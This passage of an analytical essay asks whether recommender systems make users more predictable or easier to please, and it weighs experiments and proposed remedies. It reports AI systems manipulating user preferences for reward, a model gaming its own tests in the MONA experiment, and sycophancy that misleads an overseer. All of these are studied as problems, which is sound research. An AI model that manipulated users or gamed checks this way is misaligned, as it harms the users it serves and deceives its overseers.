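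Three other studies of AI companions provide pieces of the picture:

- In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people with AI partners explained in interviews that they became more invested because the companion was always available and demanded little effort. One described it as "instant, immediate, and very easy". This is evidence that the next use costs the person little, but interviews measure neither predictability nor ease of satisfaction.
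- *Large Language Lovers* (2026) includes a survey on how happy people are with their AI relationship, adapted from a scale for couples. It measures satisfaction, but not how much use it took to produce it, and so neither of the two properties.
- In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants rated statements such as that they had to use the companion "more and more in order to get the same pleasure from it". Agreement would be a sign of tolerance, so this does bear on ease of satisfaction. It doesn't bear on predictability.

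The 2026 simulation of addictive behaviour on short video, described in the previous section, reports when that behaviour peaks within a session. This timing doesn't show how predictable the viewers were or how easy they were to please.

### Four cases over time

The table compares what happens as four kinds of use become established. Only two entries, the predictability of exercise and the satisfaction people get from a chatbot, are based on direct measurements over time. The others are inferences from the evidence in this section.

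| | Predictability | Cost of the next use | Satisfaction from the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen exercise habit | Rises over months | Falls, but only after a costly start | Probably steady or rising |
| Endless scrolling | Probably high for opening the app, lower for what holds attention | Very low | Probably low for the last minutes of the day |
| Gambling | Probably high for returning, lower for how much is staked | Low | Falls if tolerance develops |
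| Companion chatbot | Unknown | Very low | Falls slightly for warm models, rises slightly for cold ones |

Exercise is hard to turn into a habit. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* describes a trial of 54 four-week programmes on over 61,000 American gymgoers. Of these programmes, 45% increased weekly visits while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, however, Acland and Levy (2014) paid people to go to the gym and found that attendance was still higher after the payments ended.

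Enjoying an activity may help it become a habit. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* found that, among people who took exercise classes, those who felt good tended to report later that going had become more automatic. How often they went didn't significantly predict this, but they attended only seven times on average, which may be too few to show an effect of repetition. In this case at least, becoming more predictable and enjoying the activity seem to go together.

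A more predictable routine can be less durable. Veeva's trial registration *enduring exercise habits* cites research in which people rewarded for exercising at the same time every day formed a less lasting habit than people rewarded for exercising at any time.

A person using an endless-scroll app may predictably open it at every idle moment and still react unpredictably to each video. If they dislike a video, they only have to swipe to the next one. The habit of opening the app therefore produces most of the engagement, and making the person's taste in videos predictable too would add less.

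A gambler can behave predictably in an unpredictable game. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* associates wanting with the anticipation of a reward and liking with the evaluation of the outcome. If that is right, a slot machine can keep attracting someone who no longer enjoys winning very much. The DSM-5's signs of gambling disorder include needing to bet more and more money for the same excitement (tolerance) and returning to win back losses. Such a player is harder to excite, but the higher stakes bring the operator more money. In the other three cases, tolerance would at least require the provider to supply some extra content or computing time.

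The chatbot results depended on the model's design. A warm model and a cold one had opposite effects on how much people enjoyed the same amount of use. A developer who chose between them based on first conversations would pick the warm one and overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

### What clicks can't show

Most people who exercise regularly are glad that they do, while many people who scroll wish they did it less. Neither being easy to predict nor being easy to please captures this difference. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that a recommender can't detect it from the signals it uses.

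Brown builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which we feel spontaneously, and second-order desires, which we endorse on reflection. Frankfurt's example of a conflict between them is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. Brown also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions alone. In Brown's own example, an observer who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

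Brown applies this to someone who skips one video and lets the next play for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The second video may have caught their eye even though they don't prefer it to the first. Or it may have caught their eye even though they think it a waste of time and would rather have watched the first, or something else. They may have hated it, or they may not have watched it at all because their spouse was talking to them. The recorded behavior is the same in every case. A recommender that treats it as a sign of interest will show more videos of the same kind, so Brown concludes that such systems work against people's second-order desires by design.

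The four cases mostly support his view. Attendance records may show that someone goes to the gym every Monday, and app records may show that someone scrolls every night, but neither can show whether the person is happy about it. A gambler who returns to win back losses may look like one who enjoys a regular evening out. An increase in predictability doesn't distinguish them either, because willing and unwilling users can both become more predictable.

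Yet the digital addiction experiment, which Brown cites in his support, suggests that he is right only about certain kinds of behaviour. Setting a limit on an app is also behaviour, and it reveals a lot about what someone endorses. The 78% of participants who set binding limits showed a second-order desire that their screen time alone would not have revealed. This evidence is imperfect, because the surveys encouraged people to set limits, and those who didn't may have been content with their use, unaware of a problem or uninterested in the feature. But setting a limit is still much better evidence of what someone endorses than watching twelve seconds of video.

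People's forecasts of their own behaviour may help too. The gymgoers in Acland and Levy's experiment greatly overestimated how often they would go, while the social media users in Allcott and colleagues' study slightly underestimated how much they would use their apps. Both groups seem to have erred towards what they would have liked to do.

Brown proposes that recommenders ask people what they want. That would help reluctant scrollers, but companion chatbots are a harder case. After a month of using a warm model, people were more inclined to see it as a friend and more interested in having an AI companion in future. If someone then asked them whether they endorsed wanting its company, their answers would partly reflect the model's effect on them.

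## Which tests detect which change

A platform's forecasts improve when it learns more about its users or when the users become easier to predict. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher has to hold fixed both what the platform knows about users and what it offers them.

### The same offers for everyone

In the comments on his blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Groff sketched a test of whether recommenders make people more predictable. He would expose one group of people to a recommender and keep another group away from it, then put both groups in the same environment and compare how predictable they were.

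In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used a similar design at Google to test whether the ads people see change how readily they click on ads later. An ordinary A/B test mixes this lasting effect with the immediate effect of having different ads on the page. So they added a "post-period", in which both groups see identical pages after months of seeing different ones. Any remaining difference must come from the earlier pages' effect on people. They found it basically impossible to isolate the lasting effect by statistical modelling alone, because the immediate effects are often much larger and vary with the seasons and with other updates.

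A post-period gives no results until the experiment is over. To follow changes as they happen, Google also draws a fresh random sample every day from people who normally see the old version and shows them the new version for that day only. Each day, these people and the long-term users of the new version see the same system and differ only in what they saw before.

To measure predictability with this design, a video platform could randomly assign new users either to its usual recommender or to videos in random order. After, say, three months, both groups would get the same randomly chosen offers for two weeks. A researcher would train one forecasting model for each group on the first week's choices and test it on the second week's. The models would have the same design and learn from the same number of choices. Neither would use data from the earlier three months, because a history of recommended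 videos may reveal more or less about a person than a history of random ones.

Suppose the platform's own forecast error for the exposed users fell from 0.90 bits to 0.70 bits over the three months. If the researcher's models have an error of 0.85 bits in both groups, the recommender hasn't made people more predictable. The platform must have learned about them or shown them videos that were easier to forecast. If the models' error is instead 0.85 bits for the unexposed group and 0.75 bits for the exposed group, exposure has made people more predictable by 0.10 bits, at least for this forecaster and these offers.

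The researcher would have to follow everyone originally assigned, including those who stopped using the platform. Otherwise, the departure of people who are hard to predict could look like a change in those who stayed. The researcher should also repeat some of the choices within one sitting and again days later, to separate choice noise from volatility. Groff pointed out that the exposed group may choose differently only because they know about more channels. Describing every video to both groups before the test would reduce this difference in knowledge but probably not remove it.

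### What people accept and how much they like it

The researcher can use the same two weeks to test whether people have become easier to please, by making two kinds of offers. Some are pairs of videos from which the person must pick one, and the researcher uses these to measure predictability. Others are single videos that the person can refuse, and the researcher uses these to measure how easy the person is to please. The two measurements should be separate because people can become easier to predict just by being less choosy.

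The single videos vary in quality, as judged by people outside the experiment, and in what they cost the platform at fixed prices. The researcher finds the lowest quality and the lowest cost that each person will usually accept, and asks how satisfied they were with what they watched. Acceptance alone doesn't show that a person has become easier to please, because they may keep responding to something they no longer value, as in the outcome-devaluation test. In that case, it costs the platform less to keep them engaged, but no less to satisfy them.

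The two measures together have four possible results.

| Forecast error in the exposed group | Offers that satisfy them equally well | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | The same | More predictable only, like a man who starts always taking the first film on the list |
| The same | Worse or cheaper | Easier to please only, like Alice with her unhealthy diet |
| Lower | Worse or cheaper | Both, possibly through one change, such as stronger wants |
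| The same | The same | Neither, so any improvement in the platform's forecasts has another cause |

Either measure could also move the other way, for instance if the exposed group became more demanding.

Groff expected that his experiment might find nothing, and thought a null result would be interesting only if he had access to a real platform's algorithm and a comparable amount of data. Large platforms already have some of what the test needs. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook's "holdout group", users whom the company excludes from all the changes it is testing so that it can measure their combined effect over time. Collis wanted a long experiment because users can take a while to adjust. But a holdout group usually gets an older version of the product that still has a recommender, so comparing the group with other users measures only the effect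 of the newer changes.

### Forecast error and diversity

Most researchers have only records of what people watched or bought. The entropy of those records is an even worse guide to whether preferences have changed than the platform's forecast error, because it depends directly on what the platform offers. If a viewer picks at random from ten films, the entropy of their choice is 3.3 bits. If the platform then offers only two films, the entropy falls to 1 bit, even though the viewer's preferences haven't changed.

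Measures of variety in people's consumption have the same weakness. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates two years of online shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. Simulated people take a recommended item with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The paradox is that recommenders seem to make each person's consumption more varied while making the whole population's less varied.

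At the end of the two years, people with higher adoption rates had more varied consumption in the music data, while the effects in the shopping data were milder and mixed. But within each run, each person's consumption became less varied over time at every adoption rate. The paper concludes that the gains in individual diversity are illusory.

Yet the adoption rates include zero, at which nobody takes a recommendation, and variety falls over time there too. The fall therefore can't by itself be attributed to recommendations. It probably comes from how the simulated people choose for themselves, since 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often consumed before. The run with zero adoption serves as the unexposed group, and compared with that group, the recommenders did make music listening more varied.

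The paper measures individual variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person has consumed every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 if one item dominates. It ignores items the person has never tried, so someone who plays one artist 100 times and nobody else scores 0, as if their listening were perfectly varied. Someone who plays one artist 91 times and nine others once each scores 0.81, which counts as less varied, even though this listener is harder to predict. A forecaster who knows these proportions has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the second listener's next play and none about the first's. The paper notes a related case, in which one recommender improved the score by redistributing plays among music that people already listened to, not by getting them to explore.

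Variety can also increase in a real service without any change in preferences. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix introduced it. The researchers all worked for Netflix.

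The improvements moved viewing from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones. People played 1.2% more distinct titles and watched 0.37% more hours. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which tastes stay fixed. In the model, a recommender that has little information about someone's taste for a less popular title recommends a hit instead, and a better recommender needs less data to find a good match. This agrees with Haupt's theoretical result that errors in measuring preferences tend to favour the majority's choice.

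The satisfaction figures are harder to interpret. People watched a substantial part of 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but a slightly smaller share of their plays earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommendations led people to play additional titles that suited them less well. The same pattern would appear if people had become less demanding, so that they played more titles but enjoyed each one slightly less. The experiment can't rule this out because it wasn't followed by a period in which everyone was offered the same titles, though 60 days of routine improvements seems a short time for people's standards to change.

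### Clicks on ads, willingness to pay and regret

Google's research on ads comes closer to measuring what people will accept. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind the post by Hohnhold and colleagues, reports that people change their "inherent propensity" to click on ads in response to the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked. Poor ads make people less willing to click, which Google calls ads blindness, and good ads make them more willing, which it calls ads sightedness. In ten experiments with different versions of the ad system, each group's average willingness moved gradually towards a new level.

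Ads sightedness, in which good ads make people more likely to click on ads, is a real case where people probably become easier to please but slightly harder to predict. The click rate for ads is far below one half. In a study of search advertising that Hardt and colleagues cite, it was about 2.3% for the second ad on the page. If good ads raise the rate from 2% to 3%, people accept more of what the system offers, but a forecaster who knows only the average rate faces 0.19 bits of uncertainty about each ad instead of 0.14.

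Willingness to pay measures how much someone wants a service, so it can detect a rise in intensity. It can miss a wider acceptance range, because a person who is happy with almost anything may not pay much for any one item. It can also rise when addiction makes someone worse off. It doesn't measure predictability.

Surveys on whether people regret their use also don't measure predictability. They can identify reluctant users, but they miss people whose preferences have changed so much that they are glad of the change. Alice would report no regrets about her diet. To detect the change in her preferences, a researcher would also have to survey her before she used the assistant, or compare her with similar people who had never used it. The distance measure in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation would detect Alice's change, but it can stay at zero when choices only become less random.

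### Performative power

Performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data, might seem a natural way to measure both changes. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where U is the set of people, z(u) is person u's data now, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm used model f, and dist is a measure of the distance between the two. "Sup" means that P takes the model with the largest effect.

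The investigator chooses what z contains and how to measure distance, and the result depends on both choices. If z is the uncertainty about a person's choices in a fixed test, P measures how far the firm could change their predictability. If z is the lowest quality they will accept, P measures how far it could change how demanding they are. A firm could have a high P by one of these measures and a P of zero by the other. Distances also have no sign, so a firm that could only make people more demanding would get the same P as one that could only make them less demanding by the same amount.

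Nobody can try every model that a firm might use, but the effect of any one change gives a lower limit for P. Hardt and colleagues propose using the order in which a platform displays its items. If the platform swapped the top two items for every user, P would be at least as large as the resulting change in the probability that people choose the item that used to be on top. This assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person chooses.

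They apply the method to the study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second position to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per appearance, an increase of 21% over the average rate in the second position.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured such effects directly. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged some of their search results at random. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, on searches where these would naturally appear, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The researchers were thinking of an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

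Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that the order of search results would have no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks. But an effect on clicks doesn't show that the order changed anyone's preferences, because people whose preferences never change may still click on the top result if they trust the search engine or don't want to read the whole page. The extension also chose an arrangement separately for each search, so the experiment measured how the order affected that search, not whether it changed the person searching.

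Hardt and colleagues present performative power as a way to flag markets that need further investigation, and say that showing harm requires additional arguments. Showing either kind of preference change also requires additional arguments.

### Causal influence diagrams

Another method involves analyzing a system's structure for incentives instead of measuring its users. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. In its example of a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks, one arrow runs from the posts to the user's opinion, another from the opinion to the user's clicks, and a third directly from the posts to the clicks.

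A system has an instrumental control incentive over a user's opinion if it can affect its score by changing that opinion. This effect can be isolated by considering how many clicks an ordinary post would get if the user had the opinion that some other post would have given them. This is written U_{O_d}, where U is the number of clicks, d is the other post, and O_d is the opinion it would produce. Exposing people to different content and then making them identical offers for a period estimates something very similar, because it also changes the person while keeping the offer the same.

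The diagram has arrows but no numbers, so it can't show which opinion the system would gain from. Suppose a moderate user clicks on an ordinary post 20% of the time, and a political post would make that user more partisan. If partisans click on the ordinary post 30% of the time, the system gains through this route by making the user partisan. If they click 10% of the time, it gains by keeping the user moderate. If they also click 20% of the time, it gains nothing through this route either way. All three cases have the same diagram. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram "admits" an incentive, meaning that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create one.

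The diagram also does not distinguish predictability from ease of satisfaction. Everitt and colleagues introduce the example as a worry that the system will manipulate users into "clicking more predictably", but the system is scored on clicks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly describes the simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans, which was also rewarded for clicks, as polarizing users early in order to have "more consistent success" later.

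A diagram can also leave out the connection between people's past clicks and the model used to predict them. *Discovering Agents* discusses a proposal by Everitt and co-authors to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. In the usual diagram, this removes the incentive to control opinions. But the company will probably have built the user model from past clicks, so if people had reacted differently to recommendations, both the model and the policy trained on it would be different. The test in *Discovering Agents* is whether the system's behaviour would adapt if its effect on people were different. The paper treats this adaptation as a sign that the system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

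### Do deployed systems do this?

Groff doubted that today's recommenders benefit overall from changing people. Changing someone would take many recommendations, and each one also gains or loses clicks immediately. He expected these immediate effects to be far larger than the later benefit from a changed user. One commenter replied that the pressure towards changing people would be strong if their preferences were malleable and the algorithms were good enough to detect this, and thought both were likely.

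Another commenter offered the simpler explanation that a click-maximizing system shows people extreme political content because they click on it. This may make them more extreme and lead them to click on even more of it, but the system would have shown them the same content even if the content had no effect on their views.

An exposure experiment can't tell the two explanations apart, because both predict that exposed people will change. Comparing people who used a system with people who didn't can show that the system had an effect. To show that it had an incentive, a researcher has to find out what the system would have done if people couldn't change. A system can have an effect without an incentive, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where random content moved people's preferences although nothing had selected it for that purpose. An incentive can also exist without an effect. In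 the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, systems trained in the ordinary way almost never used the chance to make later forecasts easier.

The commenter who gave the simpler explanation also suggested testing for the incentive by asking whether training would still produce a system that recommended as much extreme content if that content didn't make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term. This is essentially the test in *Discovering Agents*, applied to one effect. A programmer can run it in a simulation by holding the users' preferences fixed. With real people, the nearest equivalent is to compare topics on which opinions shift easily with topics on which they hardly shift.

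The same commenter proposed letting a system choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer would click on but that polarizes those who do. A system that pursues only immediate clicks would pick the second item only to learn how people respond to it. So the researcher would also need polarizing and non-polarizing items with the same low click rate. If the system kept choosing the polarizing ones long after it had learned their click rates, it would be giving up immediate clicks in return for a changed user. The recommender simulated by Kasirzadeh and Evans did this, but nobody in the discussion knew of a real example.

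Such a result would not show which change the system was gaining from. One could repeat the test with a version of the service that shows many items at once, which removes most of the value of predicting what someone will pick. If the system still gave up clicks, it would probably be gaining from keener users. If it stopped, the earlier gain could have come from users being more predictable or from their accepting a wider range of items, because both matter mainly when the system has to guess what someone will pick.

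The clearest field evidence that a deployed system changes its users comes from Google's ads. Their effects on smartphone users were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. This case also provides direct evidence of an incentive, because engineers wrote it into the objective. In 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, with more weight on their satisfaction after clicking. A system scored this way gains when people become more willing to click.

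This is far from the outcome Russell fears. The system gains by showing people better ads, and people may have learned that the ads are worth clicking, which Russell would call a preference update. Hohnhold and colleagues measured a change in what people accept, and they report averages for whole groups, so their results can't show whether individuals became more predictable.

The evidence about recommenders of videos, news and posts is weaker. In the discussion of Groff's post, one commenter pointed out that Facebook had experimented with choosing which notifications to send using a reinforcement learning method that plans at least a little way ahead. That could create an incentive to change users, but the commenter couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have done just as well. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* describes the field studies as conflicting. Some large experiments found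 no short-term effect on political attitudes, while other research documented chains of recommendations that led to extreme content. Documenting these chains shows what a system recommends, but doesn't measure how the recommendations affect people who follow them.

No published field experiment appears to have given exposed and unexposed people the same offers and then measured both how predictable they were and how easy they were to please. Netflix regularly runs experiments large enough to do this, but its control group uses an earlier version of the recommender. Even if its 2025 experiment had included a phase in which both groups received the same offers, it would have shown only what two months of improvements did to viewers, not what years of recommendations had already done to both groups.

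## Which remedies remove which incentive

Proposals to stop systems from profiting by changing people rarely distinguish between the gain from making people predictable and the gain from making them easy to please. The earlier example with items A and B can be used to check a remedy against each change. The system earned 4 units a day from someone who was equally likely to want A or B. It earned 9 if that person always wanted A, 5 if they came to want two free items instead, 9 if they accepted both A and B, and 9 if each acceptance brought in twice as much. A remedy works against one of these changes if it reduces the system's gain from that change.

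### Knowing people better

A system has less reason to make people predictable if it already knows what they want, but it can still gain by making them want free items or want things more intensely. If it finds out each day's wish, perhaps by asking, as Brown proposes, it earns 9 units from the person as they are, the same as if they always wanted A. Making them always want A therefore adds nothing, and neither does making them willing to accept either item. A taste for free items still adds 1 unit, and greater intensity now adds 10 units instead of 5, because the system no longer loses any of the extra value to wrong guesses.

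Better information about people doesn't remove the incentive for a company that sells forecasts to change them. It reduces the system's ignorance about people but not the noise in their choices, and a system rewarded for accuracy could reduce that noise only by changing people. Knowing people better may also make it easier to find out what would change them.

### Rules about what to show

A diversity rule makes a system vary its offers. Suppose the system must show A on half of all days and B on the other half. It still earns 4 units from the original person, and it earns the same from someone who always wants A, because that person refuses every B. The system therefore no longer gains from someone's habit of always wanting A. The rule leaves the other gains unchanged. For example, a service could comply by buying a wide variety of cheap films and getting people to like them.

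Such a rule is bad for people who already know what they want, such as the opera-goer, who would get something else on half her evenings. The rule also covers only the choice of content, so a system could still gain if people got into the habit of opening the app at the same time every day.

A quality floor bars items that independent judges rate below some standard. If the free items fall below it, the system gains nothing from a taste for them. Deducting 1 unit from the system's score for every item, whatever the item really costs, would have a similar effect without anyone having to judge quality, because the score would then ignore the saving from free items. Under either rule, someone who always wants A still brings in 9 units. These rules therefore remove the incentive to make people easier to please but not the incentive to make them easier to predict, which is the one a diversity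 rule removes.

But people can become easier to please without accepting cheaper items. A quality floor protects the standard of what they get, but not how well it suits them. Someone who accepts A and B alike still brings in 9 units, even though both items meet the standard and cost the same, because the system no longer has to work out which one they want. The same is true of someone who has become keener.

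### Fewer objectionable videos at Facebook

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that comes close to testing a quality floor. It involved Facebook videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules but which people might find objectionable after seeing many of them. The researchers selected users for whom such videos made up more than 25% of what they saw, averaged over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the recommender multiplied each borderline video's score by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual scores.

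Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group. Their likes, comments and other interactions with content of all kinds rose by up to 2%.

So the change didn't reduce interactions on Facebook, at least in the short run. If the recommender had been building up a profitable taste for these videos, one might expect interactions to fall when it stopped, though three weeks may be too short to tell. The experiment can't show whether the users themselves changed. The growing gap between the groups could mean that treated users lost interest in the videos, or that the recommender received fewer clicks on them and lowered its estimate of that interest. Likes and comments also don't measure satisfaction, and the researchers did not measure predictability.

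Kalimeris and colleagues' theory shows how people's preferences could change even if the recommender only tries to learn them. In the model, a user likes an item with a probability close to σ(uᵀx), where u is the recommender's estimate of the user's preferences, x describes the item, and σ turns the score uᵀx into a probability. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%. Users drift a little towards the kinds of item that score well and away from the others, and the recommender updates its estimate to match. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that u then grows longer at every step, provided that the items are varied enough and u doesn't start at exactly zero. In their simulations, users end up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest.

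When an item's score rises from 1 to 2, the user becomes more likely to accept it, and uncertainty about their reaction falls from 0.84 bits to 0.53. The two changes happen together even without an incentive to cause either.

The simulations also suggest that removing objectionable items is a weak remedy. When these items made up 0.1% of the catalogue instead of 1%, the recommender still found them for interested users. Slowing how quickly the recommender updated its estimate of the user worked better. This conflicts with the advice that systems should know people better, because a recommender that learns quickly has less to gain from changing its users but, in this model, changes them more.

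### Scoring by earlier preferences

Under real-time reward, a system can gain by changing the person who judges it. One could prevent this by using the person's initial preferences throughout:

U_IR = Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where θ_0 is the preference state at the start. Alice's assistant would then get no credit for making her content with unhealthy food, because the Alice who asked for help would rate every such meal badly. In the example with A and B, a system that taught someone to want A every day would still score only 4 units.

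Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that this objective can cause "reward lock-in". Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he loses interest. Similarly, if Charlie initially approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically relearning people's preferences may not help, because if the system has kept someone's preferences the same, it will learn the same ones again.

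Lock-in probably also makes people more predictable, because fixed preferences are easier to forecast. A remedy for the incentive to make people easier to please may therefore also make them easier to predict.

Scoring by initial preferences can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he hates it once he lives as one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he rates each step at −10.

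Another possibility is to score the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it, as the penalty in the 2022 simulation partly does. People could then change their minds at their own pace. But the system would still make Derek a poet, and it would not be rewarded for helping people improve on what they would have become without it.

Carroll and colleagues also consider two stricter rules. One allows only policies under which a person's preferences develop just as they would have without the system. This covers changes of taste in either direction, but it would miss a drop in choice noise that left preferences unchanged. The other allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every preference state they could reach. This would rule out the assistant's policy for Alice, because she would initially rate it below doing nothing.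 But it would let a service train the opera-goer's neighbour to take the first film on the list every night, as long as he enjoyed it just as much. The second rule therefore protects people better from being made easier to please than from being made easier to predict. Both rules are also so cautious that they allow only inaction in several of the paper's examples, including Bob's.

### Short horizons

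A system that optimizes only for the next few steps gains nothing from a change whose benefits come later. Carroll and colleagues add that if a way of influencing people takes N steps, a system with a horizon shorter than N can't carry it out in training. Short horizons therefore work against slow changes of both kinds, such as instilling a habit over months or gradually lowering someone's standards.

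These remedies do nothing about influence that is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait. In a comment on Nora Ammann's blog post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, one of the researchers behind the 2022 simulation points out that clickbait may make a person more likely to click now but less predictable later.

Short horizons also prevent a system from pursuing anything good that takes time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this while still training on one step at a time. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be in the long run, and the system receives that estimate as part of its reward. The system can learn to make long-term plans that the overseer approves of, but it is not rewarded for what later happens.

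In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that almost any code would pass, because this made the coding step easy. With the new method, it learned to write better tests, even though the overseer was no better at detecting the trick.

A video service could use the same method by having editors judge whether a recommendation is likely to be good for the viewer over the coming year. The system would gain nothing from slowly cultivating a habit, or a taste that is easy to satisfy, unless the editors approved of it. The protection depends on keeping later results out of the editors' judgements. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depends on outcomes, the multi-step tricks can return. If the editors learned to approve of whatever had kept viewers watching, the system would again have an incentive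 to change people.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can win approval immediately. The system could still gain by misleading the overseer.

### Blocking particular routes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes to let a system plan ahead without giving it credit for changing people. The designer labels certain parts of the world "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy for a system to do harm by controlling them. People's preferences are the main example. The system then chooses the action a that maximizes

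U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed if the system had taken some default action ā instead.

The paper illustrates this with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the system evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it will then take the short way. By the same logic, a recommender of this kind wouldn't set out to change anyone's tastes, but it would exploit a change it had caused unintentionally.

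In principle, this method can remove both incentives. A system that taught someone to want A every day, or to like free items, would get the same score as it would have got from their old preferences. But the method removes only the incentive to change what the designer has labelled. If the label covers people's tastes but not how randomly they choose, a system can still gain by making their choices less random.

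The paper's experiment uses the news site simulated by Krueger and colleagues, where the ordinary recommender gradually encourages predictable readers to visit more often and also gives them "even more predictable tastes". The experiment's designers labelled readers' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they considered it fair to win loyalty with a good service. Tastes then drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell, while loyalty changed as before. The site could therefore still end up with a more predictable audience by keeping its predictable readers.

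The method also requires information about how people would have developed under the default action. Experiments can supply this only for the effects of a single step, so the designer has to rely on a model of the users for the rest.

### A budget for influence

Instead of removing an incentive, one can limit how far a system is allowed to act on it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences under a system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π_0:

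Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π_0[θ_t])

where d is a measure of distance. The system must keep Δ_t below a cap at every step, and the sum of all the Δ_t within a fixed budget. Because the sum counts the distance at every step, a lasting change continues to use up the budget. With a budget of 5, for example, a system could shift someone's preferences by 0.1 for 50 steps.

The budget limits both kinds of preference change, but a change of a given size uses the same amount of it whether the new preference is easier to satisfy, easier to predict or more demanding.

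It can also miss a gain in predictability, because it compares averages. Suppose a man's leaning towards comedies over thrillers is +2 on two evenings out of three and −1 on the third, in random order, and he picks a comedy whenever the number is positive. His average leaning is +1, and a forecaster who knows only these proportions has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about his choice. If a system makes his leaning +1 every evening, he always picks a comedy and the uncertainty falls to 0. His average is still +1, so Δ_t is 0. Kanwal and Tran also suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. That comparison would detect the change, because his share of comedies rises from 67% to 100%.

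Limiting an AI system's total influence matters as well as capping its influence at each step. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulate people who learn which actions to take while an AI system influences what they value. They report that the system can change people's values drastically even if its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest fixed limits on how far AI systems may affect people's values.

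Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for judging a system when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. A system would use up its influence budget by helping a compulsive gambler stop, but would use none of it by leaving him alone.

### Limits people set themselves

People can also limit a system's influence by using it less. In the digital addiction experiment, limits that people set for themselves reduced their use by 16%. A system that is used less has fewer chances to change its users and gains less from any change.

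*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models users who click less only when they notice that their opinions have changed. Each user has an innate opinion, and every recommendation they click on pulls them away from it. If their opinion has moved by more than a chosen tolerance, they divide their probability of clicking by some factor.

Suppose a user's innate opinion is 0 and she receives only recommendations at 1. After each click, her new opinion is 50% her innate opinion, 30% her previous opinion and 20% the recommendation. If she always clicks, her opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and settles at about 0.29. If she then stops clicking, it falls to about 0.11 at the next step and continues back towards 0. The paper proves that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her innate opinion, her probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The platform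 earns money from clicks, so it would rather have users who don't react this way.

This is theoretical and assumes that people can tell how far they have drifted. Someone whose standards have fallen may see nothing to correct. Alice set a limit, but training rewarded her assistant for persuading her that she no longer needed one. A limit works better if the system can't persuade the user to drop it. A limit may also make people slightly more predictable, since someone who always stops after half an hour is easy to predict.

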